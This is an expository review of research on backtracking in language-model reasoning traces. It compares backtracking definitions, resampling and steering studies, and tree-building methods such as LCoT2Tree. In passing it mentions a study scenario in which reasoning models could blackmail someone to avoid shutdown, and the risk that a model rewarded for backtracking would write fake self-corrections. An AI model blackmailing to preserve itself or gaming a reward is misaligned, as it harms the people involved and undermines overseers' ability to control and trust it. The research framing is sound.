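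They tested the idea by turning the successful topologies into written instructions and placing them before the problem. The five strongest models gained 5.3 percentage points on average, and the five weakest lost 3.6. The baseline had no instructions, so other sensible advice might have helped the strong models just as much.

A topology looks like a problem behavior graph, but its nodes are kinds of activity rather than states of the problem. Each element can appear only once, so the diagram can't show a return to an earlier point, even when backtracking is one of its nodes. It also joins edges from many traces, so there may be no single trace that follows the whole path.

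### What each study counts as backtracking

Two more studies define backtracking in other ways. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, counted it because changes of direction can make a trace harder to follow. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, trained models to find the best explanation for a set of observations, and counted backtracking to see how the training affected their reasoning. The table compares these definitions with the earlier ones and with the strict sense used for problem behavior graphs.

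| | What counts | Stated exclusions | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict sense | Leaving the current line of work and resuming from an earlier state | Corrections within the same line of work | Returns in a graph |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Explicitly revising an approach after detecting an error | None in the definition | Occurrences per trace |
| Li, Kargupta and colleagues | Revisiting and correcting earlier reasoning | None in the definition | Score from 0 to 2, adjusted for length |
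| Roytburg and colleagues | Revising or abandoning an earlier step, approach or calculation | Minor arithmetic errors, rephrasing, added detail | Number of steps |
| Salimi and colleagues | Explicitly identifying an error or flaw and changing direction | Comparing two valid paths, a "however" without an admitted error | Occurrences per trace |

Five invented events show how much the choice of definition matters:

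- **Corrected sum:** "8 × 4 = 36. Wait, that's wrong, it's 32."
- **Dropped hypothesis:** "Maybe the car's battery is dead. But the lights work, so it isn't. Maybe it's the starter."
- **Return after a dead end:** "The 7 is left over. That doesn't work, so go back and use the 8s to make 1."
- **Unannounced return:** "32 − 8 = 24. 8 ÷ 8 = 1."
- **Second method:** "So the answer is 720. Alternatively, fix one person's seat and count again."

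The next table applies the written definitions to these events. A model given the full instructions might decide some cases differently.

| | Strict sense | Gandhi | Li, Kargupta | Roytburg | Salimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected sum | No | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dropped hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Return after a dead end | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unannounced return | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
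| Second method | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No |

A trace with one event of each kind would contain four instances of backtracking in the strict sense and two under Salimi and colleagues' definition. Only the return after a dead end would count under both. Salimi and colleagues record dropped hypotheses in a separate category for ruling out alternatives. It is unclear whether Gandhi and colleagues would count the corrected sum, because they describe backtracking both as revising an approach and as replacing an earlier step.

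Even a single study may apply different standards. For mathematics, Roytburg and colleagues tell the coding model to look for corrected calculations but ignore minor arithmetic errors. The model must therefore classify errors as minor or not. For science questions, their criteria include corrected sign errors. They also ask whether four suggested approaches in a row count as four instances of backtracking, one or none. When they compared the model's results with human coding, kappa was 0.71 for whether a trace contained any backtracking but only 0.23 for the exact number of steps.

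The published averages are therefore not comparable. Li, Kargupta and colleagues rate how clearly backtracking is present, and give models an average adjusted score of 0.30 on the problems also given to people. Salimi and colleagues count the backtracking passages in each trace, and report that their training raised the average for a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.69 to 1.09.

Comparing figures within one study is safer, but training can change how explicitly a model writes out its steps. Late in its Countdown training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one solution after another until it found the right one. A count that includes only explicit revisions could then fall even if the model returned to the starting numbers just as often. Training can also raise the count. Salimi and colleagues decided not to reward backtracking directly, because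 a model could earn the reward by writing artificial self-corrections without reasoning any better.

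## Sentence labels tested by resampling and steering

A label describes what a sentence looks like, so a researcher has to intervene to find out what the sentence does. The researcher can remove the sentence, let the model continue from that point, and see whether it reaches a different answer, or can alter the model's internal activity so that it writes more or fewer sentences of a given kind. Two studies from June 2025, which share two authors and use related labels, tried these interventions on labeled traces.

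### The labels in *Thought Anchors*

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) give that name to sentences with an outsized effect on the rest of the trace. They used GPT-4o to sort sentences into eight categories. The last column shows where the sentences of the constructed Game of 24 trace would probably go.

| Category | What the sentence does | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates the problem | 1 |
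| Plan generation | Decides on a plan of action | Possibly 4 |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, formula or detail without calculating | |
| Active computation | Calculates or rearranges | 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses confusion, re-evaluates or backtracks | 4 |
| Result consolidation | Summarizes intermediate results | |
| Self checking | Verifies earlier steps | 7 |
| Final answer emission | States the final answer | |

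Active computation accounted for 33 percent of the sentences, fact retrieval for 20, plan generation for 16 and uncertainty management for 14. Under the instructions given to GPT-4o, uncertainty management also includes proposing alternative plans, so "Hmm, I'm confused" and a switch to a new method can have the same label.

### Counterfactual importance

A simple test of a sentence's effect is to interrupt the trace before and after it, make the model answer immediately each time, and compare the answers. When Bogdan and colleagues did this, sentences labeled as active computation changed the answers most. But the test underestimates the effect of a sentence that starts a useful calculation, because the model has to answer before doing the calculation.

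Their main measure, counterfactual importance, lets the model finish. For each sentence, the procedure is:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, have the model complete it 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model write a replacement and everything after it, again 100 times.
3. Discard the completions from step 2 in which the replacement means much the same as the original. A small language model converts both sentences to lists of numbers, and the researchers keep the completion only if the similarity of the two lists is below 0.8, the median in their data.
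4. Compare the remaining answers with those from step 1.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

importance = Σ p(a) ln [ p(a) / q(a) ]

Here p(a) is the share of the remaining step 2 completions that give answer a, and q(a) is the share of step 1 completions that give it.

Take sentence 4 of the Game of 24 trace, "Wait, maybe use the 8s to make 1." Suppose that the model solves the puzzle in 90 of the 100 completions that keep the sentence. When the model has to replace it, 60 of the 100 replacements express the same idea, and 54 of those completions succeed. The other 40 start differently, and 20 succeed. If we count only "solved" and "not solved" as answers, the importance of the sentence is

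0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.51

Without step 3, the success rate after removal would be 74 percent and the score only 0.10, because most replacements would have restored the idea.

The score doesn't show whether a sentence helps. If keeping a sentence lowered the success rate from 90 to 50 percent, it would still score 0.37.

### Which sentences changed the answer

The researchers ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They chose ten problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, since a sentence can hardly affect an answer that is always right or always wrong. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, and they excluded sentences written after more than 98 percent of completions agreed on the answer.

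Plan generation and uncertainty management had higher average importance than fact retrieval and active computation. The same was true of a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems. Self checking scored low, but this could be partly because checks tend to come late, when there is less left to change.

Calculations probably score low because they follow from earlier choices. Once the model has chosen a method, it will usually do the same calculation even if a researcher deletes the first attempt. So fewer completions remain after step 3 for calculations than for plans, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores based on fewer than about ten completions are unreliable. But small samples tend to inflate this kind of score, so noise alone would be more likely to raise the average for calculations than to lower it. A bigger limitation is that both models worked on the same ten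 problems.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each and got 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. The expected success rate fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13. That sentence begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value", according to an online summary by Bogdan and Macar, also titled *Thought Anchors*. The model then converted the number to decimal, got 419,430, found that this needs 19 bits, noticed the conflict with 20 and eventually traced the error to the leading zero. The test that forces an immediate answer did not detect the importance of sentence 13, because the model had not yet calculated anything new.

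In a problem behavior graph, sentence 13 would lead to a second arrow from the starting state, because the conversion goes back to 66666 and doesn't use the 20 bits. This is branching and backtracking in the strict sense. We know this only from the content of the sentence, since a plan that continued from the 20 bits could have had the same importance score.

The researchers also measured how each sentence affects the probability of a particular later sentence. In one incorrect trace, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s there are in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It got 187 − 98 = 89 and wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That sentence raised the probability that the model would later decide to go through every step again by 0.32, and it also made several other checks more likely. But the model had counted 48 fours in the units place when there are 49, and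 it never found this mistake, so its final answer was still wrong.

These results are good evidence that some sentences labeled as plans or doubts influence the answer. They are weaker evidence about backtracking. The paper's abstract describes thought anchors as typically planning or backtracking sentences, but the category tested also includes expressions of confusion and re-evaluations that don't lead back to an earlier state. Removing a sentence such as "Wait, maybe use the 8s to make 1" removes both the pause and the new idea, so the score can't show which of them mattered.

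### Ideas that reappear later

Step 3 checks only the replacement sentence, but a model that starts differently may still arrive at the deleted idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep only completions in which nothing similar reappears anywhere. They also count how many times they have to intervene before an idea stops reappearing, and call this the idea's resilience.

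In the Game of 24 example, suppose that 15 of the 40 completions that started differently later used the 8s to make 1. Suppose also that 14 of those 15 succeeded, but only 6 of the other 25 did, perhaps by finding the other solution, 7 × 8 − 4 × 8. The importance of sentence 4 would then rise from 0.51 to 1.22.

The correction changed the results of a test in which Macar and colleagues gave four reasoning models a scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They labeled the sentences with categories suited to the scenario. All the categories had roughly equal importance under the original measure, but plan generation stood out under the stricter one. This supports the finding about planning in a setting outside mathematics, though their categories did not include uncertainty or backtracking.

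A five-day project from 2026, *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, applied these methods to invented court cases and got a different result. They resampled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's reasoning on 18 cases with ambiguous evidence, and found that the most important sentences mostly recalled facts. They suggest this is because a judge has to weigh many facts, whereas mathematics depends more on planning. Fact retrieval was also very common in these traces, so it could account for most of the top sentences without having the highest average importance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that plans and doubts matter most in every kind of task.

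Other researchers have criticized resampling itself. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that it takes a lot of computation, doesn't measure local effects and doesn't show how one unit affects another. The last objection leaves out the sentence-to-sentence scores, though these do combine direct effects with effects that pass through other sentences. The amount of computation is a real obstacle, since at 100 completions per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400 completions. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that small classifiers can predict a sentence's importance from the model's internal activity, which would avoid most of this computation.

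### Labels for the steering study

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, changed the model's activity instead of its text. They chose six labels after reading 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o:

| Label | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Initializing | Restates the task and gives its first thoughts |
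| Deduction | Draws a conclusion from its current approach |
| Adding knowledge | Brings in facts it recalls |
| Example testing | Tries out an idea on examples or scenarios |
| Uncertainty estimation | States how sure or unsure it is |
| Backtracking | Abandons its current approach and explores another |

GPT-4o labeled the traces using one-line definitions and split any sentence that contained more than one behavior. The definition of backtracking was only that the model "decides to change its approach", without specifying where it resumes.

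The paper illustrates the labels with a riddle about something that has cities but no houses (a map). After rejecting a city without residential buildings, the model writes, "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities", and GPT-4o labels this backtracking. The labeled version also contains remarks about a deforested area and a dry riverbed that are not in the trace printed above it. Either GPT-4o rewrote the text or the two versions come from different runs. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed a behavior or labeled one that wasn't there.

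### From a label to a direction

Each layer of a language model represents every token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. If the activations in backtracking passages differ consistently from those in other passages, adding that difference while the model writes might make it backtrack more often.

To find the difference, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to creative problem solving. Three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output worked on them, writing at most 1,000 tokens per task, and GPT-4o labeled the results. For each layer, the researchers then calculated:

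steering vector = average activation in backtracking passages − average activation in all traces

They included the token just before each passage, because the model's backtracking may already be determined at that point. They also rescaled the vector to the length of the average activation.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 4) in all traces and (5, 4) in backtracking passages. The difference is (2, 0). Rescaling it to the length of (3, 4), which is 5, gives (5, 0). Adding this vector to a token's activation of (2, 6) gives (7, 6), and subtracting it gives (−3, 6). Real activations have more than a thousand numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

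Each layer has one such vector. To choose among them, the researchers estimated how much adding each one would change the model's next-token predictions. They skipped early layers where the vectors closely resembled the model's representations of particular words, because they wanted to control a behavior rather than the use of those words.

### What adding and subtracting the vector changed

The researchers tested the vectors on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking vector increased the share of tokens that GPT-4o labeled backtracking, and subtracting it reduced the share. The vectors for uncertainty estimation and example testing had corresponding effects, which were consistent across the models. This supports the claim that the activations contain a direction that affects how often the model writes text of this kind, which counting labels alone could not have shown.

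It doesn't follow that the direction controls backtracking in the strict sense. The same annotator supplied the labels for building the vector and for judging its effect. If GPT-4o tends to label any sentence with "Wait" as backtracking, the method will find a direction that produces "Wait", and the test will appear to confirm it. After "32 − 8 = 24, but the 7 is left over", a steered model could write any of these:

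- "Wait, let me go back to 4, 7, 8 and 8."
- "Wait, is 32 − 8 really 24?"
- "Wait, this is harder than I thought."

Only the first returns to an earlier state. A better test would steer a model on puzzles like this one and count how often it resumes from an earlier set of numbers.

The backtracking and uncertainty vectors also pointed in moderately similar directions. Venhoff and colleagues cite their steering results to argue that the two behaviors still have different mechanisms. To establish this, they would need to show that steering with each vector mainly changes the behavior it represents and has little effect on the other.

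Later work suggests that the direction doesn't represent backtracking on its own. In *Reasoning finetuning repurposes latent representations*, Ward, Lin and colleagues calculated a vector from the activations of a base model, the model before reasoning training. The vector made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. Reasoning training seems to have connected an existing direction to a new behavior, though the experiment doesn't show what the direction represented before.

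### Steering studies that count words

Several later studies depend even more on wording. *The Value Axis* (2026) classifies a whole solution as backtracking if it contains any of 13 phrases, including "Hmm" and "Actually". Of 4,550 solutions to AIME problems, 1,584 met this criterion. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) steers a model's confidence just after it has proposed an answer and measures the probability that the next word is one like "Wait" or "But". Even without steering, such a word followed at least half of the answers proposed partway through a trace. The paper uses this probability to measure whether the model is ready to commit to an answer, which is reasonable, but a model that writes "Wait" may only check the answer and keep it.

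Steering can also change more than the behavior it targets. *ReflCtrl* (2025) used keywords to divide paragraphs into reflective and other text, then steered two small models away from reflection on grade-school problems. The reflective text shrank by 75 to 85 percent, but the other text also shrank, by 34 to 44 percent. The loss of other text could be an unwanted side effect, or the models could have made fewer second attempts, whose calculations count as other text because they contain none of the keywords. *Reflection Steering* (2026) identifies a likely source of side effects. Reflective passages also differ from others in content, position and trace length, and a simple difference of averages can mix these together.

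The best evidence that such directions affect more than style comes from *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which derived a vector from traces with deliberately inserted arithmetic errors and measured its effect on accuracy on ordinary mathematics benchmarks. Adding the vector modestly improved the accuracy of all four models, and subtracting it reduced accuracy. The paper suggests that the vector mainly captures criticism of arithmetic, which helps little on competition problems where the model lacks the necessary knowledge. Adding the vector at every step can also make a model revise work that was already correct.

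## Trees drawn from the wording of a trace

Sentence labels don't record where a new attempt starts, and drawing problem behavior graphs by hand is too slow for traces of several thousand words. Since 2025, several groups have used software to cut traces at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and then a language model to judge how the pieces fit together. The resulting tree has visible branches, but they depend on how the reasoning model worded its trace and how the annotating model read it.

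### The five stages of LCoT2Tree

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, introduced LCoT2Tree, a program that turns a long chain of thought into a tree. It works in five stages, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 makes the judgments in stages 1, 3 and 4:

1. **Sketch.** DeepSeek-V3 summarizes the trace as a numbered list of the steps that lead to the answer. The instructions tell it to leave out backtracking and rechecks.
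2. **Split.** The program cuts the trace at cue words. For DeepSeek's models these are "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" and four phrases containing "verify". Each piece is called a thought.
3. **Assign depth.** DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more steps in the sketch. A thought that matches step 3 goes at depth 3.
4. **Label the relation.** DeepSeek-V3 compares each thought with the one just before it and labels it as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification.
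5. **Build the tree.** The program adds the thoughts in order.

The label "backtracking" here means revising or correcting the previous step. A switch to an alternative approach counts as "exploration", so many cases of backtracking in the strict sense would get that label.

The branches come from the insertion rule in stage 5. Let s be the first step that the new thought matches, and d the depth of the last node in the tree so far:

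- If s > d, the new thought becomes a child of the last node.
- If s ≤ d, the program goes back to the most recent node at depth s − 1 and starts a new branch there.

A thought that matches several steps becomes a chain of nodes, one for each step.

### The example trace as a tree

For the constructed Game of 24 trace, the sketch would probably have three steps: 8 ÷ 8 = 1, then 7 − 1 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. The failed attempt with 8 × 4 is missing because the sketch leaves out dead ends. The only cue word in the trace is the "Wait" in sentence 4, so there are two thoughts, sentences 1–3 and sentences 4–7. The opening thought is the root, at depth 0, and the second thought covers all three steps:

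```
depth 0           depth 1       depth 2       depth 3
sentences 1–3 --- 8 ÷ 8 = 1 --- 7 − 1 = 6 --- 6 × 4 = 24
```

This tree has no branches. The solver abandoned one attempt and returned to the original numbers, but the tree includes that attempt in its root instead of showing it as a separate branch.

Now suppose that sentence 2 began with "Hmm" and sentence 7 with "Let me verify". The arithmetic is the same, but there are now four thoughts. DeepSeek-V3 has to match the failed attempt to some step, because its instructions allow only the opening thought to go unmatched. If it chooses step 1 for the failed attempt and step 3 for the check, the tree becomes:

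```
depth 0        depth 1           depth 2         depth 3

sentence 1 -+- 8 × 4, 32 − 8
            |
            +- 8 ÷ 8 = 1 ------- 7 − 1 = 6 --+-- 6 × 4 = 24

|

+-- check
```

The first branch is correct, since both attempts start from 4, 7, 8 and 8. The second appears only because of the rule: the check is no deeper than the last node, so the program goes back one level and attaches the check there, although the solver never returned to 4 and 6 to try something else. A reader could discount this branch because of its "verification" label, but a simple count of branches would include it.

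The rule can also attach a thought to the wrong node. Suppose the solver made 1 from the two 8s, then went back to the earlier 32 and subtracted 7. If DeepSeek-V3 assigned the subtraction to depth 2, the program would attach it to the most recent node at depth 1, which is 8 ÷ 8 = 1. The tree would then show the solver continuing from a state that doesn't contain a 32.

### Predicting correct answers from the shape of a tree

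Jiang and colleagues tested whether these trees could be used to predict if an answer was correct. For each of five models and four benchmarks, they collected about 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses, so guessing would be right half the time. They compared a classifier that used only the length of the response with a graph neural network, which learns from the nodes of a graph and the connections between them. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

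| | Length alone | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 74.1 | 80.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 67.1 | 70.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 60.0 | 72.4 |
| All four combined | 66.3 | 71.1 |
| Average | 69.8 | 75.4 |

The trees did better for all five models, with average gains of 3.9 to 8.3 percentage points, but branching alone doesn't account for the gain. Each node also carries the number of tokens up to that point, so the network can use the response's length and how that length is distributed. The network is also a much more flexible classifier than the logistic regression that used length. A fairer test would give the same network the same thoughts and token counts arranged in a single line.

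The researchers used a method that identifies which connections in a tree most influence the network's prediction. They found four common patterns in incorrect responses: many explorations or checks starting from one node (over-branching), repeated thoughts within a single step (step redundancy), a nearly straight path to a deep step, and a jump over several steps. Too much and too little branching were therefore both associated with errors.

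*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a compatible result. Correct traces often had planning steps near the start with a moderate number of branches, while incorrect traces were more often linear. In LCoT2Tree, however, a node can be over-branched because the model checked the same result ten times, which isn't branching in the strict sense.

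The choice of cue words can also affect comparisons between models. Jiang and colleagues trained another classifier to identify which model produced a tree. On MATH, it distinguished R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from DeepSeek-R1 68 percent of the time and from Grok-3-mini 93 percent of the time. They interpret the second figure as a sign of fundamentally different reasoning styles. But they split Grok's traces with eight additional cues, including "Now" and "Let's check", so the classifier may have partly detected the different splitting rule.

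Another experiment used the trees to choose among ten answers to the same problem. On difficult MATH problems, the answer with the best-scoring tree was correct 66 percent of the time for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, compared with 57 percent for the shortest answer. A simple majority vote did much better, at 80 percent. Weighting the votes by tree score raised this to 82 percent but made no difference for QwQ-32B.

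### The failed-step fraction

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, relied more heavily on a model's judgment. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the whole trace and asked it to draw a graph with one node per step, coloring successful steps blue and failed attempts pink. The instructions told it to start each new attempt from the earlier step it builds on, and not from the dead end before it. The researchers then calculated:

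failed-step fraction = number of failed nodes / number of all nodes

If Claude drew the Game of 24 trace with a node for each of the five operations and one each for the problem, the check and the answer, two of the eight nodes would be pink, a fraction of 0.25. If it merged the two failed operations into one node, the fraction would be 1/7, or 0.14.

"Failed" means the model abandoned the attempt, whether or not its steps were correct. A model that makes a mistake in its first line and never reconsiders can reach a wrong answer with a failed-step fraction of 0.

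The study covered 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions. Each of ten models answered every question 16 times. Two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini, were proprietary, but the researchers could obtain their traces. To keep difficult questions from distorting the result, they compared each trace only with the same model's other traces for the same question. If those traces have an average failed-step fraction of 0.30, for example, a trace with 0.10 counts as −0.20. The regression that Li, Fan and colleagues ran on their sentence labels had no such control.

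Traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct for all ten models in both subjects. Shorter traces and traces with less reviewing of earlier work also tended to do better, but these patterns were less consistent. In mathematics, for instance, Claude did better when it reviewed more.

Feng and colleagues then used the fraction to choose one of 64 answers. On AIME 2025, choosing the trace with the lowest fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random choice. They call this causal evidence, but choosing among finished traces doesn't change them, so the result shows only that the fraction predicts success. They also didn't compare this method with a majority vote, the obvious alternative.

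### Removing failed attempts

A second experiment changed the traces. The researchers took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120B, and had Claude mark where each failed attempt began. They cut the trace at the end of a failed attempt and had the model generate eight continuations from that point. They then repeated this with the attempt deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer.

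| | Attempt kept | Attempt deleted | Attempt summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed attempt | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed attempt | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, first failed attempt | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, last failed attempt | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that failed attempts bias what a model does next, even after it has backtracked. The experiment shows that the failed attempts lowered the chance of success, but it is less clear that they did so after backtracking. The trace stopped at the end of the failed attempt, so some continuations may have carried on with that attempt instead of backtracking.

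The test also used only traces that had ended in a wrong answer, so deleting almost any substantial passage might have helped by giving the model a fresh start. Deleting passages of equal length from steps marked successful would show whether deleting failed attempts helps more.

*ARBOR* (2026), which uses a different kind of analysis, reports that abandoning an unfinished branch mostly just uses extra tokens and was about as common in correct traces as in incorrect ones. Depending on the task, models returned to the abandoned branch in between a fifth and seven tenths of cases. Leaving a complete, correct solution to try something else was more harmful. Most traces that did this still ended correctly, but between a sixth and a third of the failing traces had contained a correct solution at some point. The failed-step fraction doesn't distinguish an abandoned correct solution from an abandoned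 dead end, since both can be pink.

### Thought trees for code

*Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to programming tasks. Software groups sentences into segments using words such as "wait" and "alternatively", sentence length, and the boundaries of code passages. A language model then reads the segments in order and can attach each one to any earlier segment as a continuation, a contrast or a rephrasing. Because this method doesn't need a summary, a failed attempt no longer has to match a step of the successful solution.

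But the definition of contrast changes the shape of the tree. A contrasting segment proposes an alternative to its parent, so in the Game of 24 trace the idea of making 1 from the 8s would probably be a child of the attempt with 8 × 4, which it replaces. LCoT2Tree's second diagram puts the two attempts side by side. A model that tries five ideas in turn could therefore produce a wide tree in LCoT2Tree but a deep one if each idea is coded as a contrast to the one before.

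The researchers collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on three benchmarks. They made harder versions of the tasks by chaining two or three programs, so that the output of one became the input of the next. They then trained classifiers on the original tasks, using features of the tree, the wording and the length, and tested them at all three levels of difficulty.

They call the structure of a trace a strong predictor of correctness, with an accuracy of up to 89 percent. The table compares their results with the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome, calculated from each model's overall success rate. In CRUXEval, the model has to give the output of a short function, and in SAFIM it has to fill in a missing block of code. All figures are percentages.

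| | DeepSeek-R1: guess | DeepSeek-R1: classifier | QwQ-32B: guess | QwQ-32B: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, one program | 94 | 88 | 83 | 89 |
| CRUXEval, two programs | 79 | 75 | 75 | 77 |
| CRUXEval, three programs | 79 | 73 | 72 | 74 |
| SAFIM, one program | 69 | 79 | 51 | 79 |
| SAFIM, two programs | 83 | 83 | 87 | 74 |
| SAFIM, three programs | 84 | 81 | 91 | 71 |

The classifier clearly beat the guess in only three of the twelve cases, all on single programs. A classifier that does worse than such a guess can still be useful, because always guessing "correct" never finds a failure. But the results don't support the claim that structure is a strong predictor in general. The classifiers also relied heavily on size and wording, with length and variety of vocabulary among the most important features, though removing the tree features lowered accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 on SAFIM.

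Fang and colleagues also had the models retry some failed tasks, with added advice to keep their reasoning short. DeepSeek-R1 solved 16 of 20 single-program CRUXEval tasks on the retry, but only 10 of 66 tasks with three programs. The researchers retried only traces already known to be wrong, and they don't report how often a second attempt without the advice would have succeeded.

### Bursts of backtracking

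Trees show where attempts start, but a researcher may also want to know how changes of mind are spaced over a trace. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied this in 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025. It treated each non-empty line as one segment, without splitting at cue words or drawing trees. A typical trace had between 300 and 400 segments.

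Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning turned off, then gave each segment a backtracking score, which the researchers treat as a measure of severity. Their definition of backtracking includes redoing a derivation or revisiting an assumption, as well as abandoning an approach, so many of the events they count aren't backtracking in the strict sense.

Segments that score above a chosen threshold count as events. Two successive events belong to the same burst if the second starts no more than 500 words after the first. Suppose a trace has events starting at words 1,000, 1,300, 1,700 and 4,000. The first three form a burst, even though the first and third are 700 words apart, and the fourth stands alone. The trace has one burst with at least two events, and that burst contains 75 percent of the trace's events.

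At a threshold of 20, correct traces for AIME 2024 averaged 1.9 such bursts and incorrect traces averaged 4.8. Incorrect traces had more bursts in all twelve combinations of model and dataset tested, and changing the 500-word limit to 250 or 1,000 didn't reverse this.

Much of the difference comes from length. The median incorrect trace for AIME 2024 was 2.6 times as long as the median correct one, and incorrect traces had 2.5 times as many bursts, so the number of bursts per 1,000 words was about the same. The researchers therefore also divided every trace into 20 equal parts. In the last part, 4 to 5 percent of segments in correct traces were events, compared with 21 to 25 percent in incorrect ones. Length alone doesn't explain this difference, but a model that has found the answer usually spends the end of its trace confirming and stating it, so late backtracking may mainly show that the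 model hadn't yet settled on an answer.

Nearly all traces had at least one backtracking event at this threshold, and early backtracking was not a bad sign, since the first event tended to come earlier in correct traces. On AIME 2024, it came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in incorrect ones. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests whether models can infer explanations from evidence, found that incorrect traces had more branching, backtracking and uncertainty around the midpoint, while an unresolved contradiction was an earlier sign of failure.

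Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi propose using bursts to stop unpromising traces early. After 2,000 words, their rule discarded 22 percent of the traces for AIME 2024 and 27 percent for AIME 2025. Of the remaining traces, 73.5 and 64.5 percent were correct, compared with 73.2 and 64.5 percent of all traces, so the rule did little better than discarding traces at random. They make the rule look much stronger by comparing it with keeping only traces that finish within 2,000 words, which gives 10.0 and 6.7 percent. For finished traces, they acknowledge that a simple limit of 10,000 or 12,000 words is hard to beat.

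### Where a branch starts

Similar methods also help people read traces. *REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a viewer that splits a trace at words such as "but" and "wait", uses a model to group the pieces into larger steps, and displays them as an interactive graph. In one example, a model calculates the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle. It gets 1/2, checks this and tries another approach. The graph has an arrow labeled "backtracking" from the answer of 1/2 to the new approach. The arrow shows what the model gave up, but not which earlier state it resumed from.

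The methods therefore disagree about where to attach a new attempt:

| | What the new attempt is attached to |
|---|---|
| Problem behavior graph | The earlier state from which the solver resumes |
| Jiang and colleagues | The most recent node one level up, with levels taken from the summary |
| Feng and colleagues | The earlier step that Claude thinks it builds on |
| Fang and colleagues | Often the attempt it replaces |
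| Zhang and colleagues | The result that the model abandoned |

In all four model-based methods, the annotator infers where a branch starts. LCoT2Tree has a further difficulty because it measures depth against a summary written after the solution is known. At sentence 2 of the Game of 24 trace, the solver had no reason to think 8 × 4 was less promising than 8 ÷ 8, yet only 8 ÷ 8 has its own level in the summary. The tree shows how each thought relates to the solution the model eventually found, which may not reflect the choices open to the model at the time.

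LCoT2Tree can also start a branch at any "Wait", even one that opens a check or a correction, if the new thought goes no deeper than the last. If a model changes approach without a cue word, the tree may not branch there. Trees that record the state of the problem at each step avoid this dependence on wording, and researchers have used them to measure how often switch words mislead.

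## Trees that track the state of the problem

Newell and Simon's graphs recorded what the solver knew at each point, regardless of how the solver announced a change of direction, whereas a program that cuts a trace at "Wait" finds changes in wording. Two recent projects similarly track states, using problems with rules strict enough for a computer to calculate every state. Wurgaft and colleagues drew graphs of people playing the Game of 24. *ARBOR*, a program from October 2026, builds trees from the traces of Qwen3 models and also calculates whether the model could still have reached a solution from each state.

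### People playing the Game of 24

Each of the 640 people who thought aloud got ten puzzles, with three minutes for each. After exclusions, 4,947 attempts by 541 people remained. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a short piece of code that drew the graph. The model worked from ten examples the researchers had coded themselves. A program then checked the graphs for impossible steps, such as an operation on a number that was no longer available, and sent faulty graphs back for correction up to five times.

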